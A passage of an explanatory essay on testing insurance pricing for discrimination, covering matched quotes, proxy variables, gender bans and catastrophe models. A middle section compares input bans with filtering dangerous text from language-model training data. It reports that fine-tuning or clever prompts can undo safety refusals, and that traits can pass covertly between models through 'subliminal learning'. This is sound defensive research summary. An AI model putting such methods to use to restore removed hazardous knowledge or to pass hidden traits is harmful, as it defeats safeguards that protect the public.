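| Woman, not man | €0 | 39% | €0 | 78% |
| Same profile twice | €0 | 89% | €0 | 98% |

The birthplace result is hard to dispute. But the two studies used different countries, ages and cities, so the larger figures in 2024 do not show that the problem grew.

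The median difference between men's and women's prices is zero, so a study that compared only their average prices would have found nothing. But in 2020 the two prices were within €5 of each other in only 39 percent of pairs, compared with 89 percent of control pairs, and the differences ranged from about €173 in women's favor to €187 in men's. Some of these differences arose because companies dropped out of the results. In the pairs where the cheapest offers most favored the man, the company that made him that offer was missing from the woman's results 84 percent of the time.

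Some companies were also missing from the results for riskier drivers. One never appeared for 18-year-olds, and another appeared for every profile in Rome and Milan but only 26 percent of those in Naples. On average, 18-year-olds saw 7.1 offers and 32-year-olds saw 9.8. Technical timeouts can't account for much of this gap, because identical queries in 2020 differed by only 0.17 offers on average. Some websites had blamed timeouts when IVASS noticed something similar in 2014. A reviewer reading one company's table of factors would probably miss these omissions, because they happen in the system that connects the companies to the customer.

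To check whether the comparison website was causing the price differences, Fabris and colleagues repeated part of the test on one insurer's own site, collecting 288 quotes and 24 controls. They found the same pattern there. Drivers born in Ghana or Laos had a median surcharge of €213, and for one pair in twenty the surcharge was over €1,100.

Only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy, so no insurer could have reliably estimated the surcharge for Laos from its own claims. An insurer had once told Italy's anti-discrimination office that birthplace was a proxy for the country where a driver had learned to drive. That can't explain this company's surcharge, because its website asked when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the researchers entered a date two years before the driver got a license. Well-designed queries can therefore rule out some explanations, even if they can't establish the right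 one.

The study did not name the companies, but AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* repeated the method and identified four, two of which replied. Genertel denied using place of birth and said that unreal data creates an unreal profile, which can change the price. That doesn't explain a price difference within a matched pair very well, because both customers are invented. It is a fair concern about the quote for any single invented customer, who may not match the insurer's databases.

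Mps explained its prices by risk, saying that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and have fewer accidents. That would justify a discount for a Neapolitan living in Milan, but across the market the Milan-born driver usually got the lower price. The explanation may still be true of Mps's own prices. But IVASS had asked insurers not to use country of birth, however well it predicts claims.

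The 2024 team also varied education, and found that quotes were a median of €99 higher for drivers with no qualifications than for those with a master's degree. They suggest that education may be a proxy for age. But the insurer already knew each driver's age, and both drivers in each pair were the same age, so age can't be the whole explanation.

The website also blocked the team's automated queries, even though the team rotated its internet addresses. The team did some of the work by hand and dropped several of the values from the earlier study. A company that dislikes being tested can make testing slow and expensive, and outsiders can do little about it.

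### Neighborhoods in four US states

Insurers generally don't ask customers for their race, so a tester can't change it on the form. In a joint 2017 investigation, ProPublica and Consumer Reports changed the zip code instead. The Consumer Federation of America had found in 2015 that premiums averaged 70 percent higher in predominantly African-American neighborhoods. An insurance trade association answered that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk".

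To test that answer, the reporters needed claims costs as well as prices. They asked all 50 states and the District of Columbia for liability payouts by zip code, and only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* sets out the method:

1. The reporters obtained 30 million quotes, for 44 driver profiles, from a commercial data company. Where possible, they checked them against public rate filings.
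2. They based the main analysis on one profile, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. The other profiles gave similar results.
3. For each zip code, they divided all insurers' liability payouts by the number of insured cars.
4. For each company, they fitted one curve of premium against average payout for mostly minority zip codes and another for the rest. They then compared the two curves where payouts were high.

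In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged at least 10 percent more in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar payouts. In Texas, 9 of 18 companies did the same, and in California, 8 of 21 did. The reporters found unexplained disparities at 21 of 25 companies in Missouri. The gap appeared at every level of risk in Illinois, but only in the riskiest areas of the other states.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two Chicago neighborhoods. Insurers paid out 20 percent less per car each year in East Garfield Park, which is mostly minority, than in largely white Lake View ($172 versus $216). But Geico quoted the same safe driver 21 percent more in East Garfield Park than in Lake View ($409 versus $338).

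Insurers generally disputed the findings. The Insurance Information Institute, a trade group, pointed out that insurers do not collect information on race, but that doesn't answer a finding about zip codes. California's insurance department made a better objection, that one company's losses in a zip code may differ a lot from the industry average. Illinois regulators also called the method incomplete and oversimplified.

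An example shows why California's point matters. Suppose true costs average $200 per car in minority areas and $150 elsewhere, and half the variation in measured costs within each group is noise. Take two zip codes, one from each group, that both measure $175. On average their true costs are

200 + 0.5 × (175 − 200) = $187.50 and 150 + 0.5 × (175 − 150) = $162.50.

A company that priced perfectly by cost would then charge 15 percent more in the minority zip code, and the study would count this as a disparity. The bias disappears if the two groups have the same average cost, and it reverses if minority areas are cheaper to insure.

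ProPublica was able to check its results for Nationwide against the company's own losses, which a 2015 filing disclosed. Using these losses in place of the state's figures raised the disparity at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied from 14 to 21 percent. If noise in the state's figures had created the disparity, better figures should have reduced it. However, the correlation between the two sets of losses was only 0.43, so the industry average was a rough guide to Nationwide's costs, and one company's result doesn't show how better figures would change the disparity at others.

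The result of a test can also depend on the statistical method. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* describes how an academic named Huang reanalyzed the Illinois data for proxy discrimination. The usual formula for standard errors gave no evidence of it at any of the 34 companies, while a corrected formula gave evidence at all 34. Huang presented this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about the companies, because the data rely on neighborhood averages and inferred race.

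### The UK "ethnicity penalty"

In 2022 Citizens Advice, a UK charity, reported that people in areas with large communities of color were paying at least £280 a year more for car insurance. It based the figure on 649 test quotes for six invented customers in eight postcodes. Separately, it analyzed the insurance costs of 18,000 people who had come to it for debt advice and found that people of color paid £250 more on average.

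The charity said that crime, deprivation, traffic accidents and population density could not account for the difference between postcodes. Eight postcodes are very few for such a conclusion. A regression with those four risk factors, the area's ethnic makeup and a constant would estimate six numbers from eight areas. Eight postcodes are also weak support for the charity's national estimate of £213 million a year.

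James Dalton of the Association of British Insurers told Insurance Times that insurers "never use ethnicity as a factor when setting prices". In Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*, the industry also said that the charity's research was exploratory and could not definitively identify a cause, as the charity's report had acknowledged.

Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes a later, larger test of location. University of Bristol researchers obtained more than 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Drivers in more deprived areas paid 15 to 20 percent more than the researchers could directly link to the risk factors they studied. Again, the figure depends on which risk factors the researchers could measure.

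The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, could get the missing information. Its research, published in December 2025, used records of 6.1 million policies from insurers that represented 57 percent of the market before the FCA cleaned the data. The records included the expected claims cost that each insurer's model had calculated for each policy. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues compared premiums between areas, adjusting for that cost, the customer's age, whether the area was urban, and details of the policy.

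Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, where people from minority ethnic backgrounds make up 43 percent of the population, a difference of almost £300 fell to £28 on an average premium of £627. In Bradford, the unexplained part was £13 on an average of £543. The remaining effect was statistically significant, but Barakov and colleagues could not be sure of its cause because they did not have the insurers' full algorithms. They also noted that Citizens Advice had no data on actual or expected claims costs for its debt clients.

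This is strong evidence that premiums follow the insurers' cost estimates, but weaker evidence that the estimates are right. If an insurer's model overstates the cost of insuring people in Luton, adjusting for the model's estimates makes the overcharge look justified.

The FCA team compared the estimates with the claims insurers had actually paid. Expected costs exceeded actual costs by a broadly constant amount in most areas, with a slightly larger gap in those with the highest minority populations. The larger gap might suggest some overestimation in those areas, but the pattern reversed when the team removed policies with zero claims costs. The team could not run the main regression on actual claims costs because they were missing or zero for 53 percent of the policies.

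### What quotes leave out

Test quotes show only the prices offered to new customers, and most customers are not new. According to the FCA's *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, 72 percent of policies in its data had renewed automatically. HFW's *FCA focus on retail insurance* describes "price walking", in which insurers raised prices year after year for customers who renewed. Quotes for invented new customers could not have revealed this practice, which the FCA has banned for home and car insurance, however many were collected. Nor could they have revealed Allstate's plan in Maryland.

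Renewal prices can also depend on old information. NAIC notes that insurers often record some characteristics, such as a previous lapse in coverage, when a customer first buys a policy and keep them fixed for the life of the policy. A customer of ten years may therefore still pay a price based on a score from the first day, while a new quote for the same person would use current information.

A tester can't vary some other inputs. An invented person has no credit history and has never driven, so a quote can't show how a real credit record or real driving would affect the price. Four of the 15 insurance products in the 2020 Italian study required a tracking device in the car. A regulator with a premium calculator can at least enter a credit score and see how the premium changes.

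Quotes also don't reveal why two prices differ. France's financial supervisor, the ACPR, addressed a similar problem with credit models in a 2021 exercise on explaining them through queries. Such queries can show which change to a loan application would move the prediction, but not whether the lender has evidence that the change makes default more or less likely.

An insurer's rate filing can sometimes show why its prices differ. Geico's December 2016 filing in Illinois, which ProPublica examined, set the base rate for property damage at $753 in East Garfield Park and $376 in Lake View. That difference accounted for most of the gap between the liability premiums of two real Geico customers in those neighborhoods. Yet the industry's average property damage payout was lower in East Garfield Park, at about $92 per car, than in Lake View, at about $104.

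In California, the disparities may have a different cause. The state lets insurers group neighboring zip codes when there are too few claims to price each one separately. The companies with the largest disparities disclosed in filings that they did this, some with clustering algorithms. ProPublica found that sparsely populated rural areas, which tend to be whiter, often ended up with a lower estimated risk than the state's accident data supported. Part of the disparity may therefore come from undercharging rural drivers, which needs a different remedy from overcharging in cities.

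## Input restrictions: banned rating factors and filtered training data

Regulators, insurers and journalists can argue for years about whether a price difference between two neighborhoods reflects cost. A legislature can avoid most of that argument by forbidding insurers to use a characteristic. The ban can be stated in one sentence, and a reviewer can check it without claims data by reading the list of variables in the rate filing. If a GLM used a banned variable, that variable would have its own row in the table of factors.

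AI developers do something similar when they remove dangerous text from a model's training data. How well either restriction works depends on whether the model can recover the missing information from what is left.

### How a proxy undoes a ban

A proxy variable is a permitted input that carries information about a forbidden one. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer's native language. In some places language closely follows ethnicity but has little direct effect on claims, so it mostly gives a model information about ethnicity. Diabetes is a harder case, because it raises health costs directly and is also more common in some ethnic groups.

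Lindholm and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. A pricing model avoids direct discrimination if it uses no protected characteristic as a rating factor. To avoid indirect discrimination, it must also not implicitly infer protected characteristics from the permitted ones. An insurer can fail this second test unintentionally, even without data on the protected characteristic, because ordinary model fitting makes the inference automatically.

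The formulas show how. Let x stand for a customer's permitted characteristics, d for the protected group, and μ(x, d) for the expected claims cost of a customer with both. A model that ignores the group estimates the average cost of everyone with the same x:

μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P(d | x)

Here P(d | x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x belongs to group d. It enters the price even if the insurer never asked about d, because the past customers with each x already had some mix of groups. The corrected price replaces it with fixed weights that are the same for every customer:

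μ*(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) P*(d)

The usual choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all customers.

Suppose that two groups, A and B, are equally large, and that members cost $400 and $600 a year to insure. The law bans the use of group membership. The insurer does know one other thing about each customer, perhaps a shopping habit, which points to the right group 90 percent of the time and has no effect of its own on cost. The blind prices, from the model that ignores the group, are

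0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 600 = $420 for customers who look like group A, and

0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 600 = $580 for customers who look like group B.

The corrected price is 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = $500 for everyone.

Several of the tests described earlier would find nothing wrong with the blind prices. Two customers who differ only in their group pay the same, so a matched pair of quotes shows no difference. The FCA's method, which adjusts premiums for the insurer's own cost estimates, would also find no gap, because each customer pays exactly what the model predicts. Checking the predictions against claims would show no error either, since customers with the second shopping habit do cost $580 on average.

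The ban still reduces the gap between the groups from $200 to $128. Members of group A now pay an average of 0.9 × 420 + 0.1 × 580 = $436, and members of group B pay an average of $564. If the feature indicates the right group with probability q, the gap is 200 × (2q − 1)².

| How often the feature identifies the group | Gap between the groups' average prices |
|---|---|
| 60% | $8 |
| 75% | $50 |
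| 90% | $128 |
| 99% | $192 |

A ban therefore works well when an insurer has only a few weak clues about who belongs to the group, but it becomes mostly ineffective when the insurer can combine many clues into a good guess, as it can with a large consumer database and a flexible model.

### When the proxy also predicts cost

Deleting the shopping habit from the model would solve the problem in that example, but most useful variables are more like diabetes than like native language. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health insurance data in which women file claims more often than men. Women make up 85 percent of the smokers and 30 percent of the non-smokers. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to their figures.

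| Claims per policy | Smokers | Non-smokers | Extra for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, actual | 0.241 | 0.214 | 13% |
| Men, actual | 0.167 | 0.159 | 5% |
| Blind price | 0.229 | 0.176 | 30% |
| Corrected price | 0.200 | 0.184 | 9% |

Smoking raises claims by 13 percent among women and 5 percent among men, yet the blind price charges smokers 30 percent more. Most of that surcharge reflects the higher probability that a smoker is a woman. The corrected price keeps smoking as a rating factor but reduces the surcharge to 9 percent, between the actual effects for men and women.

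Across all the policies, the corrected prices would cover only 110.8 expected claims when there were 112, so the insurer would have to raise every price by about 1.1 percent. Lindholm and colleagues identify this shortfall as a general side effect and propose fixes, such as choosing different weights P*(d).

Women would still pay about 4 percent more than men on average, because more of them smoke. This difference is disparate impact without proxy discrimination. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) treats proxy discrimination and gaps between groups as different problems, and a law that forbids one does not necessarily forbid the other.

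The main practical difficulty is that an insurer cannot calculate μ(x, d) without knowing d. To remove the influence of ethnicity from its prices, it has to record customers' ethnicity, which many customers would rather not give and some laws discourage insurers from collecting. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) reduces this requirement with a neural network that learns from customers whose group is known and predicts the group for the rest. On synthetic data, the network did much better than a conventional one trained only on customers with complete records. It still needs the protected characteristic for some customers.

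Someone who has the data can find proxy discrimination in real prices. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes the same four researchers' analysis of a motor insurance portfolio. Under standard pricing models, young members of one minority ethnic group would have paid more than they would if ethnicity had no direct or indirect influence on price.

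### The European ban on gender

In December 2012, European car insurers had to stop using sex, one of their best predictors, to set premiums. A 2004 EU directive had required equal premiums for men and women, but it let member states exempt insurers where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union declared it invalid from December 21, 2012.

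The court reasoned that the directive treated the situations of men and women as comparable, and that an exemption with no time limit worked against the goal of equal treatment. It did not rule that the statistics were wrong.

In *Gender in insurance pricing* (2010), the consultancy Oxera had estimated that a ban on gender as a rating factor would raise young women's car premiums by up to 25 percent on average. It also warned that the ban would not necessarily make prices gender-neutral.

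Early UK figures mostly moved in the predicted direction. Uswitch (2013), a price comparison service, compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers before and after the ban. Within a month, average premiums had risen 8 percent for women and fallen 6 percent for men, and the gap between them had shrunk from 14 percent to 2 percent. Uswitch put the increase for women aged 17 and 18 at 50 percent. Another study, reported in Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013), found a rise of 22.1 percent, or £231, for women aged 17 to 19.

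Over the longer period from November 2012 to November 2013, however, women's premiums fell by £59 overall, and only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise, of £9. These figures come from the comparison website GoCompare's analysis of 7 million quotes, cited in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016). They don't show that the ban made insurance cheaper for women, because men's and women's premiums can both fall for unrelated reasons. The gap between them is a better measure of the ban's effect than the level of either.

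Confused.com, another comparison website, has tracked that gap for years. The figures in the table come from its *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026) and from two reports of its earlier data, youTalk-insurance's *Research shows women are really ‘better’ drivers than men* (2018) and Auto Express's *Men pay £101 more for car insurance than women*.

| Date | How much more men paid on average |
|---|---|
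| December 2011, before the ban | £121 |
| Start of the ban | As little as £27 |
| 2016 | £101 |
| July 2017 | £120 |
| September 2025 | £149 |
| September 2026 | £136 |

The gap between men's and women's average premiums nearly closed when insurers stopped using gender, then returned to about its old size in pounds. In September 2026, men paid an average of £764 and women £628. Confused.com explains that insurers price other factors that differ between men's and women's quotes, including mileage, occupation, claims history and type of car.

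Either proxies or real differences in risk could produce this pattern. If men drive further and in more powerful cars, they would pay more on average even under the corrected price, just as women did in the smoking example. The averages can't separate the two explanations; that would require the insurers' models and claims data that include each driver's gender.

Occupation is the most disputed of these variables because many jobs are mostly male or mostly female. Fitch Ratings, a credit rating agency, defended its use in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*. Fitch cited a 2011 survey in which harbour ship pilots, who were mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, who were mostly women. Owners of mobile discos, who drive late at night, got the highest quotes.

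The survey shows that occupation can carry real information about driving. It is weak evidence about proxies, though, because it predates the ban. Insurers could still use gender itself in 2011, so inferring it from job titles would have improved their models much less.

### The insurers' case for pricing by cost

Insurers argue that the whole approach is mistaken, and that people should pay what they cost to insure. ABI (2010), a research paper for the Association of British Insurers, reported that insurers used gender only where it was related to differences in risk. It found that neither sex was systematically overcharged relative to cost, and argued that overcharging would be unsustainable because a rival could offer the overcharged customers a lower price. NAMIC also puts correlation with losses first in its objection to rational explanations.

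Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018) gives two economic arguments for risk-based pricing. Adverse selection occurs when a uniform premium deters low-risk customers and attracts high-risk ones. Moral hazard occurs when insurance changes behavior. For example, a uniform premium might make fast cars cheaper to insure, and some of their drivers might then take more risks.

The earlier example shows how adverse selection works. Suppose one insurer charges everyone the corrected price of $500, while a rival uses the shopping habit and offers $450 to customers who look like group A. Those customers cost $420 on average, so the rival profits. If they all switch, the first insurer is left with customers who pay $500 but cost $580 on average. It must then abandon the corrected price or lose an average of $80 per policy.

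This is a good argument against voluntary restraint by one insurer, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds them all. Low-risk drivers also can't easily leave the market when the law requires them to carry insurance, though they can buy less optional cover. The moral hazard argument doesn't apply to characteristics that people can't change in response to a price, such as ethnicity. It does apply to type of car, because a ban on using it to set prices would encourage people to buy faster cars.

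The insurers' remaining objection is about fairness. At the corrected price, each member of group A pays $100 more than they cost to insure, which subsidizes group B. Some legislatures accept that subsidy for gender but not for age. An examiner can measure the size of the subsidy, but the legislature decides whether to allow it.

### Testing outcomes instead

Two works of legal scholarship argue that hiding an input is not enough to prevent discrimination. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact in which a seemingly neutral variable is useful to a company at least partly because it correlates with membership in a protected group. They argue that AI systems with enough data will discriminate in this way whenever the banned characteristic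 predicts the outcome and the permitted data do not measure the underlying cause more directly. Removing the most obvious proxies then leads the model to use less obvious ones.

Their argument implies that better data can sometimes reduce an insurer's incentive to infer a banned factor. If men have more accidents because they drive more miles, an insurer that measures mileage accurately gains less from guessing which drivers are men.

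Talia Gillis makes a related argument about loans in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). Gillis used mortgage data to simulate lenders that set prices by algorithm, and found that protected characteristics could still influence prices when they were excluded as inputs. Including them could even reduce gaps between groups, since a variable may predict default differently for different groups, and a model without those characteristics has to average across the groups. Gillis proposes that regulators examine the prices an algorithm produces instead of its inputs.

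Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. The law also calls for testing, so an insurer would have to look for unfair effects even if it uses no banned variables.

Colorado has made more progress on governance and documentation rules than on testing. In 2023 its Division of Insurance adopted a regulation on how life insurers must govern and document these models. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that the Division extended the regulation to private car and health insurers on August 20, 2025. According to Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* (2025), these insurers had to submit a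 progress report by December 1, 2025, and comply fully by July 1, 2026.

The regulation requires insurers to describe their quantitative testing for unfair discrimination, but the Division has waived that item. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver covers life, car and health insurers, and lasts for each line of business until the Division adopts testing rules for it. A 2023 draft of the rules for life insurers would have required them to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approvals and premiums. For car insurance, the Division was still designing a data request in the spring of 2025, when the American Academy of Actuaries' *Academy Comments to CO DOI on PPA Data Call* (2025) offered suggestions on the template.

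Estimating customers' race can make a price gap look smaller or larger than it is. In the two-group example, the true gap between the groups' average blind prices is $128. An examiner who guesses each customer's group with 90 percent accuracy, from information unrelated to the price, would mix some of each group into the other and measure only $102. If the examiner instead guesses from the same shopping habit that the insurer uses, the measured gap is $580 − $420 = $160, which is too large. Addresses affect car premiums and also help to predict race, so a test for car insurance could easily overstate the gap in the same way.

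To use an outcome test, a regulator also has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and whether to compare all customers or only those with similar driving records. If the test adjusts for every variable in the model, it will find no gap, even if those variables include strong proxies. Banning an input avoids these decisions, which helps explain why legislatures keep passing bans.

### Filtering what a language model learns from

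A frontier model first learns from an enormous collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. Its developer then adjusts its behavior with further training, and usually tries to prevent dangerous answers at this stage by teaching the model to refuse. But the knowledge behind those answers remains in the weights, and people can often extract it with clever prompts or a little more training. Filtering the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge.

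O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the most detailed public test of this idea. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (word-pieces) of text. Some models learned from all of the data. For the others, the team removed documents related to biological threats:

1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics.
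2. A simple search looked for documents containing two or more of these terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed without further checks.
3. In the strong version of the filter, the team removed everything the search had caught, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in a shorter final stage.
4. In the weak version, a small classifier gave the documents from the final stage a second look and let some of them back in, so that the filter removed only 4.96 percent of them.

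The classifier and search together used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the raw test, where chance is 25 percent, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also ran a second version in which the model rated each answer separately.

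On that second version, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted efforts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier defenses. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly weakened a competing safeguard added after pretraining.

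O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information it receives after training. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers add that an attacker with a good search tool could read the same papers directly, so the model might not help much.

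Anthropic's results were more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compared models trained with and without it. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they count only the part above the 25 percent that guessing would score:

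(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33 percent.

Two-thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained after filtering. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss. The results can't be compared directly with those of *Deep Ignorance* because the models, questions and filters were different. Anthropic also did not test whether further training could restore what the filter had removed.

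Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can score well in testing and still fail in use. They tested several ways to detect harmful documents on text written by AI. The best was a large model given a written description of what to flag, which scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on all the data. They suspect that real pretraining documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

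An examiner would likewise need to see how a filter affects the trained model, as well as how accurate the filter is, before issuing any future certificate based on it. Tests on larger models would also help, since O'Brien and colleagues leave open how the benefits of filtering change with scale.

An outside examiner currently has very little to check. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, attributed this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright. OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). An insurance reviewer given an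 equally brief statement about a rating plan could at least look for the banned variable in the table.

### How far the comparison with proxies goes

A model can guess a driver's gender from their car and job because gender is related to many other things in the data. But a specific fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model can't work it out from text on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why their filter worked, and the proxy problem is therefore less serious for precise technical knowledge than for insurance. The problem could get worse as models improve at reasoning, because a strong model may derive some of the missing facts from ordinary science.

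The comparison with insurance is closer for tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, because they do not depend on any particular fact and a model can learn them from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. They found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain for bad behavior than unfiltered ones. Earlier studies found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to trick with prompts. Removing the most objectionable documents seems to be about as ineffective here as removing one obvious proxy is in insurance.

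The two restrictions also apply at different times. An insurer barred from using gender must leave it out of every price calculation. A training filter applies only during training, so a user can still paste an excluded document into the conversation. To match the insurance rule, a developer would also have to restrict what users and search tools can give the model.

Both approaches need somebody to hold the forbidden information. Calculating the corrected insurance price requires data on the protected group. A data filter requires examples of dangerous text to train the classifier, and dangerous questions to test the result. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

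The comparison with proxies fails for subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the experiment. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They train a "student" model on these numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may then respond with "Purrfect!" and sometimes names the cat.

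The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues found that it generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. A simplified version goes as follows:

1. The teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then shift by a small amount Δ.
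2. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.
3. One step of training the student to match that output shifts its weights by αJᵀJΔ, where α is the size of the step.
4. The overlap between the student's shift and the teacher's is Δᵀ(αJᵀJΔ) = α‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or at worst not at all, whatever the input was about. If the two models had started from different weights, J would differ between them and the last step would not follow.

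*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of further training that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. The mathematics is compatible with this, because it gives the direction in which the student moves but not how far. Under other training methods, the movement could be too small to matter. The paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. If LoRA is the cause, a developer could avoid much of the problem by using another training method.

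An insurance proxy is a pattern in the world, so any company with similar customers will find it. Someone who knows the protected characteristic for a sample of customers can search for proxies by testing which variables predict that characteristic. The signal in the number sequences is tied to one family of models, and a person or an unrelated model could read the numbers without learning anything about cats. A filter that looks for dangerous content would find nothing in them, so the examiner would have to rely on the developer's records of which model generated each dataset and which weights that model started from.

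## Vendor and catastrophe models: approving a model its owner keeps secret

Many insurers buy a credit score or an estimate of a home's fire risk from an outside company instead of building their own model. That company sells the same product to their competitors and treats the details as trade secrets. When a regulator sends the insurer an objection about a vendor's model, the insurer may not know the answer. The regulator then has to get it from the vendor, which sells no insurance and usually needs no insurance license.

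Florida has dealt with this problem since the 1990s for one type of vendor model, the hurricane catastrophe model. Its inspectors go to the vendor's offices, where they can read the source code and see the trade secrets without making them public.

### What a catastrophe model computes

A catastrophe model uses simulated disasters in place of a long claims record. For hurricanes, it works in three stages:

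1. It generates many thousands of years of imaginary hurricanes, whose number, strength and paths follow patterns in the historical record.
2. For each storm, it calculates the wind at every insured building and estimates how much of the building's value that wind would destroy, given the building's age, roof and construction.
3. It applies each policy's deductible and limit to find what the insurer would pay.

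Suppose a simulation covers 50,000 years, and a house has a claim in 2,500 of them. If the insurer pays $24,000 per claim on average, the total is $60 million, and the expected cost, called the loss cost, is $60 million / 50,000 = $1,200 a year. It enters the premium much as the pure premium does for a car.

The simulation also gives the probable maximum loss, which describes rare, very bad years. The insurer adds up its losses on all policies in each simulated year and ranks the totals. Out of 50,000 years, the 500th largest total is the loss the insurer should expect to reach or exceed about once a century.

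An insurer with 10,000 cars can compare its pure premium with real claims every year, but nobody can do this for a loss that a model predicts once a century. If the model is right, the chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years is 0.99^30, or about 74 percent. If the model is badly wrong and the loss really comes once in 50 years, the chance is still 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. Thirty years without the loss are therefore weak evidence for either figure.

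Past claims can test the second and third stages. A vendor can feed in the winds of a real hurricane and compare the model's losses with what insurers paid. But this doesn't show how often such storms will occur, and the historical record of storms is thin too. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) describes an update in which the vendor Verisk added the 2021 and 2022 seasons to its model. The new set of simulated storms changed loss costs by up to 25 percent in several counties. Verisk attributed the increases to Hurricanes Ian and Nicole, which both struck in 2022. In the Florida Panhandle, the simulated storms became less frequent because no hurricane had made landfall there in either season.

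### Florida's standards and test runs

Florida's legislature created the commission behind that report in 1995. Insurers filing home insurance rates in the state must estimate hurricane losses with a method or model the commission has found accurate or reliable, and they may not adjust it. However, a 2023 law lets them average the results of two or more models, according to Insurance Journal.

The commission has twelve seats for state officials, actuaries and academics. When it published its current rules in the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), five of the seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics, meteorology and computer system design. With those seats empty, the commission depends even more on its inspectors.

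The 2025 edition has 38 standards, which cover the simulated weather, the statistics, the damage estimates, the insurance calculations, the software and the people who built the model. The commission revises them every odd-numbered year. A vendor must give evidence that its model meets each standard, and qualified experts must sign for each group of standards.

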